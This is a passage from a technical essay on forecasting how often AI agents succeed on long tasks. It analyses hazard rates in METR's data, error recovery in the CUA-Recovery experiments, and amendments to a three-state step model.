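| Falling (*k* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 50% | 43% |

Agreement between runs is evidence of a rising hazard because differences between tasks flatten the overall curve. If runs agree very often, those differences must be large, so success on each individual task has to fall steeply to produce the curve that METR observes.

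Zhao applied this to METR's public runs on its original task collection (TH1.0) and on the expanded one (TH1.1). The two collections share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check of the first. Zhao estimated 1/*k* for each model, where a value above 1 means a falling hazard. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1 in either collection, but this does not rule out falling hazards.

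The five strongest models in TH1.0 (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had horizons of at least 100 minutes. Their estimates of 1/*k* lie between 0.24 and 0.43, and all five intervals are entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard. For o3 and GPT-5, the ordinary curve already has a slope slightly above 1, which constant hazards cannot produce.

These estimates pair runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. A shared technical fault might make runs launched together succeed or fail together. That would look like a difference between tasks and bias the result towards a rising hazard.

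In TH1.1, the result depends on the source of the human times. With all tasks included, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. None of the ten did when only tasks that people had been timed completing were included. Six models could be tested on only the tasks with estimated times, and none of those had intervals below 1 either. Mixing two kinds of task can create or hide a rise, and so can errors in the recorded times. Zhao could not establish which explanation is right. Only five of the ten models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those had intervals below 1.

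The conclusions also rest on several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- A long task behaves like a short one continued, so a two-hour task is as risky in its first hour as a one-hour task.
- The spread of difficulty is the same among long tasks as among short ones.
- Once a task's difficulty is fixed, runs in different batches are independent.
- The choice of tasks to run more often doesn't distort the comparison between lengths.
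- Success across tasks follows the log-logistic curve.

The assumption about continuing a short task matters most, because METR doesn't test the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that, across tasks, difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. A four-hour task may be more than four times as risky as a one-hour task because people chose harder problems for it, even if the agent works as reliably in the last hour as in the first.

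I think Zhao's negative result is the secure one.

It follows from the mathematics alone, whereas the evidence for a rising hazard depends on every assumption in the list. If the hazard does rise, METR's smooth curve partly reflects two opposing effects, and a forecast can be right on average for a group of tasks but far too high for a longer version of any one of them.

### Testing the same task at several lengths

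Running nested tasks repeatedly removes the need for the most important assumption. Suppose each task has a 20-step and a 40-step version, and the agent runs both several times. If the hazard is constant within each task, average success at 40 steps should equal the average chance that two 20-step runs of the same task both succeed, whatever the mix of tasks. In the example above, that chance is 70%. If the hazard is seven times as high after step 20, success at 40 steps is 44%, and differences between tasks can't explain the shortfall.

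The forecaster can then use labels on the long runs to find which rate changed, by calculating *q*, *r* and *b* separately for blocks of steps, such as 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. Each rate counts only the steps that began in the relevant state. Average accuracy by position, which Mittal reported, can't show which rate changed because it mixes new errors with the effects of old ones.

Rates by position are subject to selection bias. Only runs that have survived contribute to the later positions, and these are mostly on safer tasks, so the hazard can seem to fall when it is constant or even rising. The bias can also go the other way. *MedCTA* (2026), a test of agents that use clinical tools, reports accuracy by how many opening steps match a reference solution, and notes that the tasks with longer matching openings are also the hardest. Comparing early and late positions within the same task, using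 only runs that reached both, removes most of the bias.

Agents may make more errors at late steps because the work is harder or because of what they have done before. To find out which, the forecaster can start some runs at step 150 from a correct state with a short summary of the earlier steps, and others from the same state with the full record of a correct run. If both groups make more errors than agents do at step 1, the late steps are probably harder. If only the group with the full record does, the long history is the more likely cause.

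A third group of runs can receive a record with planted errors that have already been corrected. Any further rise in this group's error rate would be a lasting effect of the errors, such as self-conditioning. The runs that receive errors should be chosen at random, so that hard tasks can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues reviewed the evidence that errors lead to more errors and accepted only two results as support for a causal effect, one from planted errors and one from repeated runs of the same model on the same task.

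Corrected errors don't necessarily do harm. Duan and colleagues looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent recovered from the first before making the second. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the second errors, slightly more than the 51.7% for all errors in the study. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But the types of error an agent has already corrected are also likely to be the easier ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that agents learn from recovering.

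Some demands appear only in very long runs, such as continuing to work after the context window fills and the software has to drop earlier work. *The Horizon Gap* reports, however, that the simulated businesses in Vending-Bench sometimes collapsed into loops from which the agents rarely recovered, with no clear link to when the context filled up. A forecaster can test whether a full context window explains a sudden drop in success by running tasks of the same length with a smaller or larger context limit. If the drop still occurs at the same point, something else is causing it.

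### Restarting runs after an error

Errors that have lasted a long time are less likely to end soon. In Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks, agents recovered from 55% of errors, and half of those recoveries took at most two steps. So about 27% of all errors ended within two steps, or roughly 15% per step. At that rate, most of the remaining errors would have ended within another five steps, but only about 38% of them ever did. Some of these runs may have finished before the agent could recover, but the recovery rate probably falls sharply the longer an error lasts.

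A recovery rate that falls with time since the error could be misleading in the same way as a falling hazard across tasks. If some errors are easy to correct and others nearly impossible, agents correct the easy ones first, and the rate falls even if no error gets harder with time. To test whether errors do get harder to correct, an experimenter has to let agents take over at different points after the same error.

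Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-Recovery* with six agents that operate a computer. They joined short office and personal tasks into 100 long ones, in which a wrong value from one part could spread to the next. In 619 failed runs, they identified the *root cause*, the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed each run to a point 0 to 25 steps after the root cause, and let the same agent continue with its own history. The agent received no warning and could take up to 100 more steps.

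The table gives the share of starting points from which at least one of three attempts completed the whole task.

| Steps after the error | Starting points, all agents | GPT 5.5 | Kimi-K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 20.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 443 | 24.3% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 373 | 20.9% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 328 | 20.1% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
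| 20 | 273 | 25.5% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 231 | 18.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The other two agents never exceeded 1.2%. The three strongest agents did not decline steadily over the first 20 steps. All four agents in the table did worse at 25 steps than at 20, and Hu and colleagues point out that by then the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's context, which held only the last 20 screenshots. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 more often noticed that something was wrong at 25 steps than at 20, so the symptoms of a mistake may become easier to see while its cause becomes harder to find.

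The samples are too small to establish this. GPT 5.5 had 69 starting points across all six distances, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 139. For each model, the drop between 20 and 25 steps is about one starting point.

The rows also contain different errors. Hu and colleagues left out a starting point if the evidence of the error had already appeared or the run had ended, so the later rows contain only errors that stayed hidden for a long time. A cleaner comparison would follow the 231 failures in the last row through all six distances.

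The first row may be the most informative. Agents that took over immediately after the error still completed few of the tasks, so the error's age can't account for much of the difficulty they faced. But these success rates aren't estimates of *r*, because they cover only errors that the agent had already failed to correct once, and success also required finishing the rest of the task. Noticing the problem helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognised an earlier mistake and 12.2% when it didn't.

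### Errors that surface at the end

In 602 of the 619 failures, evidence of the error appeared by the end of the run, and in 361 of those (60%) it first appeared at the final step. The median delay between the error and its first evidence was 17 steps. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the model wrongly reported that it had finished.

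With delays this long, annotators of 20-step runs would miss many errors, so the measured *q* would be too low. Wang and colleagues found even longer delays relative to the length of the run. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom typically appeared another 67% of the run later. In a 200-step run, an error at step 36 would stay hidden for 134 steps.

Late-surfacing errors are easy to mistake for a one-off risk at the end of the task, such as giving the answer in the wrong format or stopping too early, but the two have opposite implications for a forecast. If an agent gets through 20 steps of work 96% of the time and then gives an acceptable final answer 92% of the time, its success rate on 20-step tasks is 88%. Raising that rate to the tenth power gives a forecast of 29% at 200 steps. But the agent has to give only one final answer, so its true success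 rate is 0.96^10 × 0.92, or 61%.

If the failures at the final step come from errors hidden in earlier work, they will become more common as tasks get longer, and 61% will be too high. Counting final-step failures at two or three task lengths can show whether this is happening. Some failures do originate at the end of a task. Hu and colleagues classified 10.8% of root causes as stopping or reporting success too early, and another 12.7% as running out of permitted actions.

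### Amending the model

Each cause calls for a different change to the three-state model.

If the forecast missed because task types differ, the forecaster calculates a separate forecast for each type and takes their weighted average. With a share *w* of type A and the rest type B, success is *w* × *S*<sub>A</sub>(*N*) + (1 − *w*) × *S*<sub>B</sub>(*N*). Averaging the rates first would repeat the original mistake of treating all tasks as if they had the same rates.

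**Error and recovery rates may change with position in the task.** If they do, each step gets its own matrix, and the product *Q*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>2</sub>…*Q*<sub>*N*</sub> replaces *Q*^*N*. If the error rate in the running example rises linearly from 2% to 4% over a 200-step task, the forecast success rate falls from 50% to 35%.

**Errors may become harder to recover from as they age.** The model can represent this by splitting the error state into "new error" and "old error", with a lower recovery rate for old errors. Suppose that at each step the agent recovers from 35% of new errors, 10% become old, 5% become fatal and the rest stay new. The agent never recovers from old errors, which also have a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each step. In 100 runs of 20 steps, annotators would count about 23 recoveries and 6 final failures, close to the 25 and 5 in the running example. But success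 at 200 steps would be 30% instead of 50%.

The forecast is multiplied once by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the chance that the agent fails at the final step for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. The rates for the other steps must then exclude those failures.

If a demand appears only after a run reaches a certain length, the forecaster can use one matrix before that point and another after it. The forecaster has to estimate the second matrix from long runs, because short runs end before the demand appears.

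An amended model can match the long runs that prompted the change and still be wrong. The rising error rate above gives 35% success at 200 steps, but so did raising the loss rate to 9% in the earlier example. At 320 steps, the two versions predict 15% and 19%, and telling them apart by success alone would take about 800 runs. The labels can distinguish them with far fewer runs, because in the second half of 40 runs of 200 steps, a rising error rate would produce about 66 errors and a constant rate about 38.

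Even the right kind of amendment leaves choices that the existing data can't settle. In the mixture example, half the tasks had one failure rate and half another. Suppose instead that failure rates vary smoothly between tasks, following a gamma distribution with the same average and spread. Success at 20 steps is still 82%, and two runs of the same task both succeed 69% of the time instead of 70%. The forecasts for longer tasks are very different:

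| Steps | Two types of task | Smooth variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 200 | 42% | 29% |
| 400 | 34% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |

After using the 200-step results to choose between these versions, a forecaster should test the new 400-step forecast on tasks that weren't used to make the choice. About 50 independent tasks would be enough to distinguish a 34% success rate from a 16% one. New 200-step runs would test whether the fit was luck, but only longer tasks can test the part of the curve that the amendment was meant to correct.
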